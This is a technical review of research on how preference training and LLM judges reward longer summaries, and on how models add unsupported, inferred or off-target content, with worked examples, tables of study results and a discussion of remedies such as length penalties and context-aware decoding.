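After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on judgments about which of two answers is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study from OpenAI, applied this method to summaries of posts on the website Reddit. It had three steps:

1. People read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary.
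2. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each summary a score. If two summaries score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂).
3. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 60% of the time, the reward model can match this by scoring the longer one about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40. The third step, reinforcement learning, can magnify this small difference because it pushes the language model toward whatever scores higher instead of teaching it to reproduce the 60–40 split.

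The main counterweight is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full reward for a summary is r − β log(π ÷ π₀), where π is the probability the model now gives the summary, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average reward is highest when each summary's probability is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The OpenAI team used a β of 0.05 for its largest model. At that value, the ratio of the longer summary's probability to the shorter one's could grow about 3,300-fold (1.5 to the 20th power). Real training stops well short of this limit, but it can still turn a slight preference among graders into a strong tendency in the model.

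The 60% in this example is realistic. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three collections of comparisons between answers and found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so not all of this is bias. An LLM judge can also replace the people in the first step, and any preference it has for length then passes to the model in the same way.

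### Early results on summaries

The OpenAI models learned to write longer summaries than Reddit users had written for their own posts. When the team adjusted for length, people's preference for the models' summaries fell by about 5%, but they still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length therefore accounted for part of the improvement, but not most of it.

In the second step, the reward model picked up a stronger bias toward length than the graders had. To test the model, people made small edits that improved summaries. The largest reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model favored the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

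The grading criteria may have contributed to longer summaries. When people rated individual qualities of a summary, they scored its coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but not its conciseness, so there was no specific penalty for accurate details that the reader didn't need. The models improved most on coverage, which was also strongly correlated with the overall rating.

One published example, chosen because it is short, shows what the extra words can look like. The original post asks for tips on a first date at the beach. The model without feedback training summarizes it as a question about what to bring and what to do. The model with feedback training includes the same question and adds, "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" Both additions come from the post, and the nervousness is arguably worth including, but the thanks give the reader no information.

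In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at Google with newer models and compared human feedback with feedback from an LLM judge. The average summary grew from 132 characters to 161 with human feedback and 164 with the judge's. The judge's detailed instructions listed the same four criteria as OpenAI's, which did not include conciseness.

People preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to those from the starting model 73% of the time. The team estimated that this figure would have been 61% if the summaries had been equally long, using a statistical model that predicts people's choices from the ratio of the two lengths. For the model trained on the judge's feedback, the figure fell from 71% to 59%. In both cases, the correction removed about half of the advantage over an even split. It lowered the results for helpful dialogue by only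 two or three percentage points.

This correction treats every benefit of length as a bias, even when a longer summary wins because it contains one more key fact. The true effect of padding is therefore probably smaller than 12 points.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement a model could get from length alone. They trained small Llama models to answer questions from the web, answer technical questions and hold conversations. They first grouped the answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared rewards within each band. With length held roughly constant in this way, 2% of the gain in reward remained for the web questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

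They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length: 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|. For web questions, they set the target at 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer earns 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5. The table shows how often a panel of LLM judges preferred each trained model's answers to those of the starting model.

| Task | Trained with a reward model | Trained on length alone |
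|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% |

Training on length alone must have changed more than the number of words. On web questions, the model trained this way wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained with a reward model, and won nearly as often. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers with more descriptive writing instead. The judges may also have been biased toward longer answers.

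The reward models seem to have relied on length because most of the comparisons were hard to learn from. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal throughout training. The models became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had been preferred, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

None of these tasks was summarization. Unlike a summary, the answer to an open question has no fixed amount of material to cover, so more explanation may well help.

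### When the request sets no length

An instruction such as "Summarize this" doesn't specify how much detail the reader wants. The 2020 study points out that the right length is an implicit part of the task, because it depends on the desired balance between conciseness and coverage. If the request leaves the length open, the model uses its default, which preference training helps set.

Graders have a similar problem. When they compare two summaries, they can easily see that the shorter one leaves out a fact, but if they don't know how long the summary should be, they have less reason to object to an extra fact in the longer one.

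A maximum length helps only in part. The Reddit summaries were supposed to be under 48 tokens, and the models learned to use more of that allowance than the human writers had, because people preferred the results. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), graders were instead told to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the quality ratings. This suggests that the instruction worked, although summaries of books may also differ from summaries of short posts.

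Current models adapt the length of their summaries to the source to some extent. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) reports that older models trained on a single dataset wrote summaries of a fairly fixed length, while GPT models wrote more when the source contained more. The OmniCSEval results suggest that this adjustment is incomplete, since the number of key facts in a summary varied much less than the number available. A developer could measure the effect of the default length by giving one model the same documents with and without a requested length, then counting off-target claims.

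### Some newer reward models penalize length

Developers responded to the early findings by choosing training data to discourage a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had worked, using school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct.

For each problem, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write many solutions and took one correct and one incorrect. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one.

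| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions therefore came almost entirely from choosing the longer text. The four newer models, by contrast, were good at recognizing a concise correct solution but often scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points this way.

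Some of the drop may be due to mistakes that a small model introduced when it added explanation to write the verbose versions, which a good reward model should have marked down. Even the "concise" answers, at 171 words, are long for a school problem.

The results for mathematics may not apply to other subjects either. On a general benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose somewhat with answer length (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). This may be because good answers on that benchmark tend to be longer, but it is too early to conclude that newer reward models give longer answers lower scores in every subject.

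### LLM judges differ from one another

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five LLM judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

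| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score means it chose the longer answer 20 more times than the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which is weak evidence that it really differs from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which might have led the Gemini judges to favor the longer answers, but that wouldn't explain Llama's score.

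Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Users would want this, but it means a judge that rewards completeness will often reward length too. The padded pairs show whether it also rewards length that adds nothing. None of the prompting methods in the study reduced the preference for padding in every judge. One method was a scoring guide that covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but again not conciseness.

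People also prefer longer responses to some degree. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, the measured bias toward longer responses was 12.9% for people and 17.3% for LLM judges. *REPA* (2025), which tested judges on Russian text, is more relevant to off-target content because it examined different kinds of error separately. The judges picked the longer answer most often when comparing relevance. Even then, the most affected model picked it only 57% of the time, and two others stayed below 40%.

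The most recent large comparison of summaries found no general preference for longer ones. Liu and colleagues had five models from 2026 rank human and model summaries, excluding each model's judgments of its own work. The judges ranked the human summary above each model's summary in 70% to 95% of cases, even though the human summaries were shorter relative to the source. Crowd workers did the same in 66% to 90% of cases.

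Three years earlier, Pu and colleagues had found that people preferred GPT summaries to human ones in all five tasks they tested. The study used two annotators per task, asked only which summary was better overall, and didn't control for length. Liu and colleagues argue that a single choice mixes up how fluent a summary is with how much it tells the reader. Their graders rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately before ranking the summaries. The quality of the human summaries may matter as much as the method, since some in the 2023 study were incomplete or contained facts missing from the source.

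### Does rewarding length produce off-target content?

Training a model to write longer summaries can lead it to include key facts that it would otherwise have omitted, and the improved coverage in the 2020 study suggests that this happened to some extent. But the extra length may also add off-target content. As in the ranking example in the previous section, once a model has used its best candidates, each further claim is less likely to be a key fact.

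In the closest experiment on summaries, training on overall scores made them more concise. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, had Llama-3-70B give each summary a single overall score from 1 to 5. They then trained the smaller Llama-3-8B directly on pairs of high- and low-scoring summaries, without a reward model. Conciseness rose from 0.45 to 0.51 on the automatic measure and from 0.78 to 0.84 when people did the scoring. It should have fallen if overall scores reward padding. Completeness also rose slightly on both measures.

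This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, but the experiment wasn't designed to test length. About three-quarters of the low-scoring summaries came from older models such as BART, so the model mainly learned from the pairs to write like a newer one. The conciseness score also counted whole sentences, so it could have missed unnecessary clauses within a sentence.

None of these studies trains the same summarizer with and without a length preference and then counts the off-target claims, so the link between length bias and off-target content in summaries is an inference. The inference is reasonable for models trained with the methods of 2020 to 2023, but weaker for models whose developers have since corrected for length.

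### What it costs to stop rewarding length

The simplest remedy in grading is to compare summaries of similar length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), for example, kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words. When two summaries are equally long, off-target material leaves less room for key facts, so the grader doesn't have to penalize it separately.

Developers can discourage long answers by including length in the training reward. Singhal and colleagues added (1 − length ÷ N) × σ to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is the typical spread of the rewards. An answer of half the maximum length gains half of σ, and one over the maximum receives a penalty. On conversations, this shortened the answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred them to the standard model's answers only 44% of the time. On the other two tasks, training failed because the reward stopped improving.

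Balancing the comparisons worked better in one case. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On technical questions, answers shrank from 257 to 148 tokens, and judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On web questions, once balancing had removed length as a cue, the reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

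Fein and colleagues corrected reward models for length after training. They averaged a model's internal activations for verbose answers and for concise ones, took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the model computed a score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa seems to have had little besides length to judge by, since its accuracy on the same solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%.

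These losses are measured in win rates and accuracy, which don't show how many key facts a shorter summary leaves out. The 2020 study gives a rough idea. Its largest model wrote news summaries of about 175 characters, compared with 314 for the human summaries. The model summaries' ratings rose by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale for every 100 additional characters. Rewarding brevity would probably have removed useful content from summaries this short.

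Song and colleagues measured the loss of completeness more directly by training the same model on one quality at a time. Rewarding only conciseness raised conciseness from 0.45 to 0.89 and lowered completeness from 0.58 to 0.49. Rewarding only completeness raised completeness to 0.64 and lowered conciseness by 0.01. When the score combined completeness, conciseness and faithfulness, based on key facts and individual sentences, all three improved. Conciseness rose to 0.66, less than when it was rewarded alone, and completeness rose to 0.61.

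## How content absent from the source gets in, and when it is an error

A model that tends to write too much can add content from the source or from elsewhere. Content from elsewhere, such as the average age in the melanoma example, comes from the model's training or from guesses about what the source only implies. Much of this outside content is wrong, but some is true and even useful, so researchers disagree about when to count it as an error.

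### Stored knowledge against the source

At each token, what the model learned in pretraining usually agrees with the source, but when the two conflict, the model may follow its pretraining instead. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, an early Meta model, a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two", which had been correct until the end of 2022.

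In summarization, the source more often lacks a fact than contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. If a model summarizing a melanoma trial has written "their average age was" and the abstract gives no age, the number has to come from pretraining. The training data may have included the full trial report, or many reports of cancer trials in which the average age was about 60.

Newer models still replace details in a source with more familiar ones. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models from 2026. Before releasing their paper, they also had each model write an abstract for it and told the models not to go beyond what the paper stated. All five abstracts contained errors, eight in total. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the team had measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, when it had used Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the name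 of a checking method from FaStFact to "FactCheck". In both cases the wrong term is probably more common in pretraining text. A single paper is a very small test, but one would expect these mistakes if the models' stored knowledge interfered with their use of the source.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Shi and colleagues proposed a way to give the source more weight, which they call *context-aware decoding*. The model predicts each token twice, once with the source in the prompt and once with only the instruction and the summary so far. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) describes the prediction without the source as the model's prior belief and the prediction with it as the posterior. If a token has probability p_with when the source is present and p_without when it is absent, its new score is

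p_with × (p_with ÷ p_without)^α

The program then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The adjustment raises the probability of tokens that the source makes more likely and lowers the probability of those the model would have favored without it. α sets its strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for tests in which the source contradicts what the model learned in training.

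Suppose a model summarizing the melanoma participants has written "The 533 patients", and the next word can only be one of three. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word | What it introduces | With the abstract | Without the abstract | Score (α = 0.5) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had | No earlier treatment | 32% | 8% | 0.64 | 47% |
| received | The drugs | 28% | 12% | 0.43 | 32% |
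| averaged | An age the abstract doesn't give | 40% | 80% | 0.28 | 21% |

For "had", the calculation is 0.32 × √(0.32 ÷ 0.08), or 0.64. "Averaged" would be the most likely word under ordinary decoding, but the adjustment makes it the least likely. With α = 1, its probability would fall to 9%.

The probability of "received" rises from 28% to 32%, although the drugs are off target. The formula raises the probability of whatever the source makes more likely, whether or not it is relevant to the request. It also lowers the probability of "averaged" by the same amount whether the age that follows would be right or wrong. Context-aware decoding therefore helps only with unsupported content, and it could make off-target content slightly more likely. Shi and colleagues didn't measure conciseness, so their results can't show whether this happens in practice.

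They did find large gains in factual consistency. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, an automatic consistency score for the largest LLaMA model they tested rose from 76.8 to 87.8. Scores rose by 5 to 11 points across the six models without instruction tuning, and by about 3 and 4 points for two versions of FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned.

Another test replaced the answer in a document with a random name and then asked the original question. The same LLaMA model gave the name in the document 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. The larger FLAN-T5 already did so 73.0% of the time and improved only to 77.1%, although its training had included the original questions. Like FLAN-T5, most models now used for summaries are instruction-tuned, so they probably have less to gain from the method than early models did.

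### Mutual information and copied word pairs

The logarithm of p_with ÷ p_without is the *pointwise mutual information* between the source and the token, which measures how much more likely the source makes the token. Several methods use this quantity. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) kept three keywords from the article in the prompt used to compute p_without, so that the method would penalize words that are common in writing on the same subject. They applied the penalty only when the model was uncertain about the next token.

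In one example, the chairman of a business group's economic advisers expects many Scottish businesses to have a successful 2017. An earlier mutual-information method produced a summary in which the group "issued a warning" about the economy. Warnings are common in economic news, and the version with keywords reported the forecast correctly. The average gain was small, however. Faithfulness scores, out of 100, were 60.0 with ordinary decoding, 60.1 with the earlier method and 60.8 with the new one. A sentence copied at random from the article scored 97.6, so a high faithfulness score doesn't necessarily indicate a good summary.

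A simpler method needs only one prediction per token. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) raises the score of any token that would form a pair found in the source when added after the previous token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this multiplies the token's odds against unboosted tokens by about 20. People who compared summaries found those made with the boost significantly more faithful and no less readable. But the method favors all source material equally, including off-target details. *BLooP* turns the boost off whenever the model is about to end the summary, because the boost could otherwise keep the model writing.

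### References that taught models to add

Early summarization models also added material because their training examples did. Developers trained them to give a high probability to the reference summary of each article. If the reference included the year 2016 and the article didn't, training rewarded the model for adding the year.

XSum, the dataset of BBC articles, provides about 204,000 such training examples. Most of them probably contain something the article doesn't support, given the 76.9% figure for its references. Maynez and colleagues tested four models trained on XSum and found unsupported content in 73.1% to 79.3% of the models' summaries, almost the same rate as in the references.

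The journalists and the models differed in the kinds of unsupported content they wrote. New material appeared in 73.1% of the journalists' sentences and in 63.3% to 71.5% of the models' summaries. Distorted source material appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and in 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries. Imitation of the journalists can explain the models' new material but not most of their distortions, which were more than twice as frequent as the journalists'.

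Imitation also helps explain why over 90% of the models' additions were wrong. A journalist who follows politics can write "President Obama" when the article mentions only Barack Obama and the office of president. The models learned to add such background, but had learned little of the background itself. The model pretrained on a large body of text did slightly better, and 7.8% of its summaries contained unsupported content that was entirely true, the highest share of the four models.

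Current models can summarize on request without any training on a dataset like XSum, and they add much less. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines several collections in which people marked the exact words that a source doesn't support. In summaries by the four models from 2020, 46.6% of the words were unsupported, compared with 3.0% in a 2024 collection of summaries by newer models. The annotators followed different guidelines, which may account for some of the gap. The newer summaries were also about six times as long, so the average number of unsupported words per summary fell less steeply, from 9.5 to 3.6.

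Stored knowledge still leads models to add material that isn't in the source. Iyer and Caragea cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 added more outside material to summaries of news than to summaries of legal or biomedical documents. Models see far more news in training, so they have more stored knowledge to add when they summarize it.

### Guesses from hints in the source

Some additions are inferences from the source rather than facts from memory. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a conversation in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. Betsy has to work too, and she reminds him that Tuesdays are his days to collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". This is very likely correct, but neither of them says so, and Johnny could be a nephew or Betsy's child from an earlier relationship.

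The study calls this *circumstantial inference*, a conclusion that the conversation suggests but doesn't establish. Two linguists marked the unsupported parts of summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. About 38% of these two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, the older summarization model.

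These percentages are shares of all errors, not of all summaries. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one error. The share of guesses is higher partly because other errors became rarer. Logical errors, such as reversing the order of events, made up more than half of the older models' errors but only 17% of the language models'.

Ferracane and colleagues explain the guesses with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. For example, parents don't remind each other that a child is theirs. A summary's readers weren't part of the conversation, so it may help to state what the speakers left unsaid.

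How safe such a guess is depends on the evidence. In another conversation, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game, and Cameron, who has no time to come home, calls Peyton "Honey" in reply. A model described Peyton as Cameron's daughter, but "honey" would suit a partner just as well. The stakes also vary. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is much more serious than inferring a family relationship.

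Context-aware decoding probably wouldn't prevent these guesses. The word "son" is much more likely after a conversation about a kindergarten than without one, so the formula would raise its probability as if the source had stated it.

### Newer models still infer too much

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this kind of inference is still common, though they don't give a reliable rate. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the US attempt to ban TikTok. They gave three tools five requests, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to testimony in particular court cases, and varied how many of the documents each tool received.

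Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources. Citations may have lowered NotebookLM's rate, but the tools also differ in how they find and read documents.

The unsupported statements were mostly interpretations. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a court filing as meant for lawyers, although the documents contained nothing about their intended readers. They also presented a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. Wrong names and numbers were rare, but a few answers contained invented quotations. One researcher did all the labeling, and 40 answers on a single subject are too few for a precise error rate, so the results are more useful as evidence of what kinds of errors to look for.

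*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries, with instructions to be faithful and concise. Annotators found at least one error that the study counts as hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. This is much higher than GPT-4's 23%, but the definition was also much broader and included errors such as putting two turns of the conversation in the wrong order.

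One of the study's categories, "extrinsic context", covers explanations from outside the conversation, for example a summary stating that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". A further 20.8% of the summaries presented something a speaker said as true, which the study counts as a separate fault. The TikTok answers did this with the senator's opinion.

Automatic judges often miss such errors. Given the study's definitions and some examples, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had balanced accuracies of 67% and 68% at deciding whether a summary contained a hallucination. Guessing would give 50%. Both reached about 73% when they checked only for outside explanations. Huang and Lane also found that subtle unsupported content was hard to detect even with the best method they tested. An automatic count of unsupported claims may therefore be low partly because the judge accepted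 some inferences as supported.

### Benign, questionable and unwanted additions

A simple split between supported and unsupported treats "their son" and an invented diagnosis as the same fault. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues used three labels for content that departs from the source:

- *Benign* content is clearly absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
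- *Questionable* content is a matter of opinion, because reasonable people disagree about whether it departs from the source at all.
- *Unwanted* content either contradicts the source or is new and unsupported by any knowledge.

Which models look good depends on which labels are counted. The table shows the share of each model's summaries with at least one addition of the given kinds. The models date from 2024, and the rates are for FaithBench's hard cases.

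| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 52% | 59% | 66% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 79% | 85% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet looks about as unfaithful as Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, when every addition counts as an error, but it does 20 points better when only unwanted additions count. About a fifth of Claude's summaries contained benign additions and nothing worse.

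The labels are hard to apply consistently, however. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for the choice between faithful and unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when questionable content was a separate option and benign content counted as faithful. Annotators had discussed their disagreements by then, whereas in the first round agreement was sometimes as low as zero. Huang and Lane reduced the labels to a yes-or-no judgment when they added FaithBench to their collection, which makes it easier to compare detectors across datasets but loses the distinction between a helpful addition and a harmful one.

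Like the older intrinsic and extrinsic labels, this scheme has no place for off-target content.

### The case for checking against the source alone

The strictest approach counts every addition as an error. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) takes this approach in its prompt for judging summaries of financial texts. It defines a hallucination as any claim that contradicts the source or isn't supported by it, and lists ten types, including invented causes and "unsupported inference", which means drawing conclusions beyond the text. GPT-4.1 judges each summary twice, and the summary fails if GPT-4.1 finds a fault either time. By this standard, adding "their son" is an error even if Johnny is their son.

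The main argument for such a rule is that people normally take a statement in a summary as a report of what the document contains. Suppose a summary of a company's accounts says that sales fell because of a strike, but the accounts give no reason. An investor will assume that the company gave this explanation. Even if the strike was the real cause, the summary has misled the investor about what the company disclosed. Hagar and colleagues make a similar point about journalism, where every claim needs a source that an editor can assess.

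Correcting a document can also defeat the purpose of summarizing it. A doctor may need to know that a patient's notes list the wrong drug, and a summary that silently substitutes the right one would hide the mistake. Ramnath and colleagues count a summary's correction of a speaker as an error, because the summary should report what the speaker said.

Checking against the source is also simpler because it requires only one document, while checking against outside knowledge depends on finding good evidence. Liu and colleagues, who favor the wider check, acknowledge that web searches may cover Chinese novels and some European Union laws poorly.

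### The case for outside knowledge

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. They noted that people naturally draw on what they know when they summarize, and that a good sports report shows an understanding of the game. At the time, researchers had not agreed on whether a summary could contain anything that wasn't in the source.

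Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries only against the source is especially unfair to human writers. In their view, people more often add outside information deliberately, to give useful context, while models more often make it up. Counting both as errors would then make human summaries look less reliable than they are.

They tested this with four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and look for evidence for each one. All four used GPT-5.4 to split and judge the claims. In the main test, the evidence could come from the source document or the web. On a scale where 1 means that every claim has support, human summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than those of the five models.

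The team then repeated the test without the web. The table shows the average scores from the four methods.

| Type of source | Human summaries | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Scientific papers, for general readers | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Sets of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Recorded academic talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
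| European Union laws | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

Human summaries still led in four of the five collections, so checking summaries only against the source doesn't generally put human writers at a disadvantage. The exception is the collection of scientific papers, whose human summaries are news articles for a general audience. When the team allowed evidence from the web again, the human score for this collection recovered to about the level of the other four. The writers had evidently added true background that wasn't in the papers.

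This is good evidence that strict checking can penalize accurate explanation. It is weaker evidence that people add context on purpose while models fabricate it, because the test measures whether a claim has support, not why the writer included it. The wider check could also accept a true statement that contradicts the document, as in FaithBench's example about the smell of water, because evidence from either the source or the web is enough.

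Checking every claim against the source first, then looking up only the ones that fail on the web, avoids some of these problems. Suppose two summaries each make ten claims, and the source supports eight of them. The other two are correct definitions in the first summary and made up in the second. Both summaries score 80% against the source, but after the lookup the first rises to 100% and the second stays at 80%. A claim that contradicts the source should count as an error at the first step, even if a web page supports it. The final score still doesn't show whether the reader wanted the definitions, which depends on the request.

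### Explaining technical terms

Plain-language explanation is the clearest case of readers wanting something that isn't in the source. The melanoma abstract describes the patients' cancer as "unresectable" without defining the word. A summary for patients should probably explain that surgeons can't fully remove the cancer. A check against the source alone might reject that explanation, but without it many readers wouldn't understand who took part in the trial.

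A definition explains a word the researchers used without adding to their findings, but the average age is a new claim about the patients, and readers will assume it came from the abstract. This distinction is a reasonable test for other additions, such as the full name of a politician whom an article mentions by surname. An addition that only helps readers understand the source is less likely to mislead them than one that adds a new claim.

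Explanations still need checking, because a definition can be wrong or change the meaning of a result. Comparisons are harder to check. VeriScore, one of the four methods Liu and colleagues used, does not score metaphors or opinions because no evidence could prove or disprove them, so a misleading analogy would not lower a summary's VeriScore.

### How the instruction settles what is allowed

Whether added content is an error can depend on the request. In the same study, the prompt for scientific papers told the models to write a summary that someone with no specialized background could follow, briefly define unavoidable technical terms in parentheses, and use a concrete analogy where that would help. It also told them to keep the researchers' caveats and not to strengthen any claim. The prompts for the other four collections forbade information that wasn't in the source. Adding a short definition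 of "unresectable" would therefore follow the prompt for scientific papers but break the others.

The models were allowed to explain the scientific papers, but the papers supported a larger share of the models' claims than of the journalists'. The models seem to have explained less than the journalists, who wrote their articles for the public without seeing the prompt. In such a task, a lower rate of unsupported claims isn't necessarily better, because the summary may leave difficult terms unexplained.

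A prompt that asks only for a summary gives the model and the grader no indication of whether the reader wants explanations or how long the summary should be. A developer can avoid this by stating in the prompt which additions are welcome and giving the grader the same rule. For a medical abstract, the rule might allow definitions of terms but no new facts about the patients or the treatment.

Clear instructions seem to make models' summaries somewhat more faithful. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people rated human summaries as more faithful than the models' 74% of the time with a one-sentence prompt and 68% of the time with detailed prompts. When the models also had to review their drafts for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, the figure fell to 64%. The test used only 120 sources, so differences this small could be due to chance.

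## How length affects faithfulness, and what errors do to readers

Cutting surplus content from a summary doesn't make the rest of it accurate. A model might describe the participants in the melanoma trial in one sentence: "The trial enrolled 533 patients with unresectable stage III–IV melanoma, whose average age was 61." FineSurE would give this sentence full marks for conciseness because it carries two key facts, although the age is not in the abstract. If the model instead copied out the whole abstract, the summary would be completely faithful. But if the abstract made 30 claims and only three matched the reference, the summary's conciseness would be 10%.

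Conciseness and faithfulness are more closely linked when researchers count claims instead of sentences. If the reference implies every claim in a summary, and the source supports the reference, the source also supports the whole summary. A perfect conciseness score, meaning 100% claim precision, would therefore guarantee faithfulness. The highest claim precision of any system in TracSum was 71.3%.

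A longer summary also has more chances to contain an error. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are unsupported and these errors occur at random. About 10% of its five-claim summaries will contain at least one error, compared with 36% of its 22-claim summaries and 64% of its 50-claim summaries. Longer summaries will therefore score worse in a study that counts faulty summaries, but not in one that measures the share of claims that are faulty. For some models, claims at the end of a summary also seem to be less reliable than those at the start, which would make length more harmful.

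### Errors near the end of long summaries

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarizing Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30% of the source's length. The team divided each summary into five equal parts and split the sentences into atomic claims. An entailment model scored each claim against every source sentence, and the team kept the highest score, where 1 means full support.

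The table gives the average score for each part of the long summaries by two of the models. The late drop is the average score of the first four parts minus the score of the last, in points out of 100.

| Model | Source length | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
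| Mistral-7B | 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

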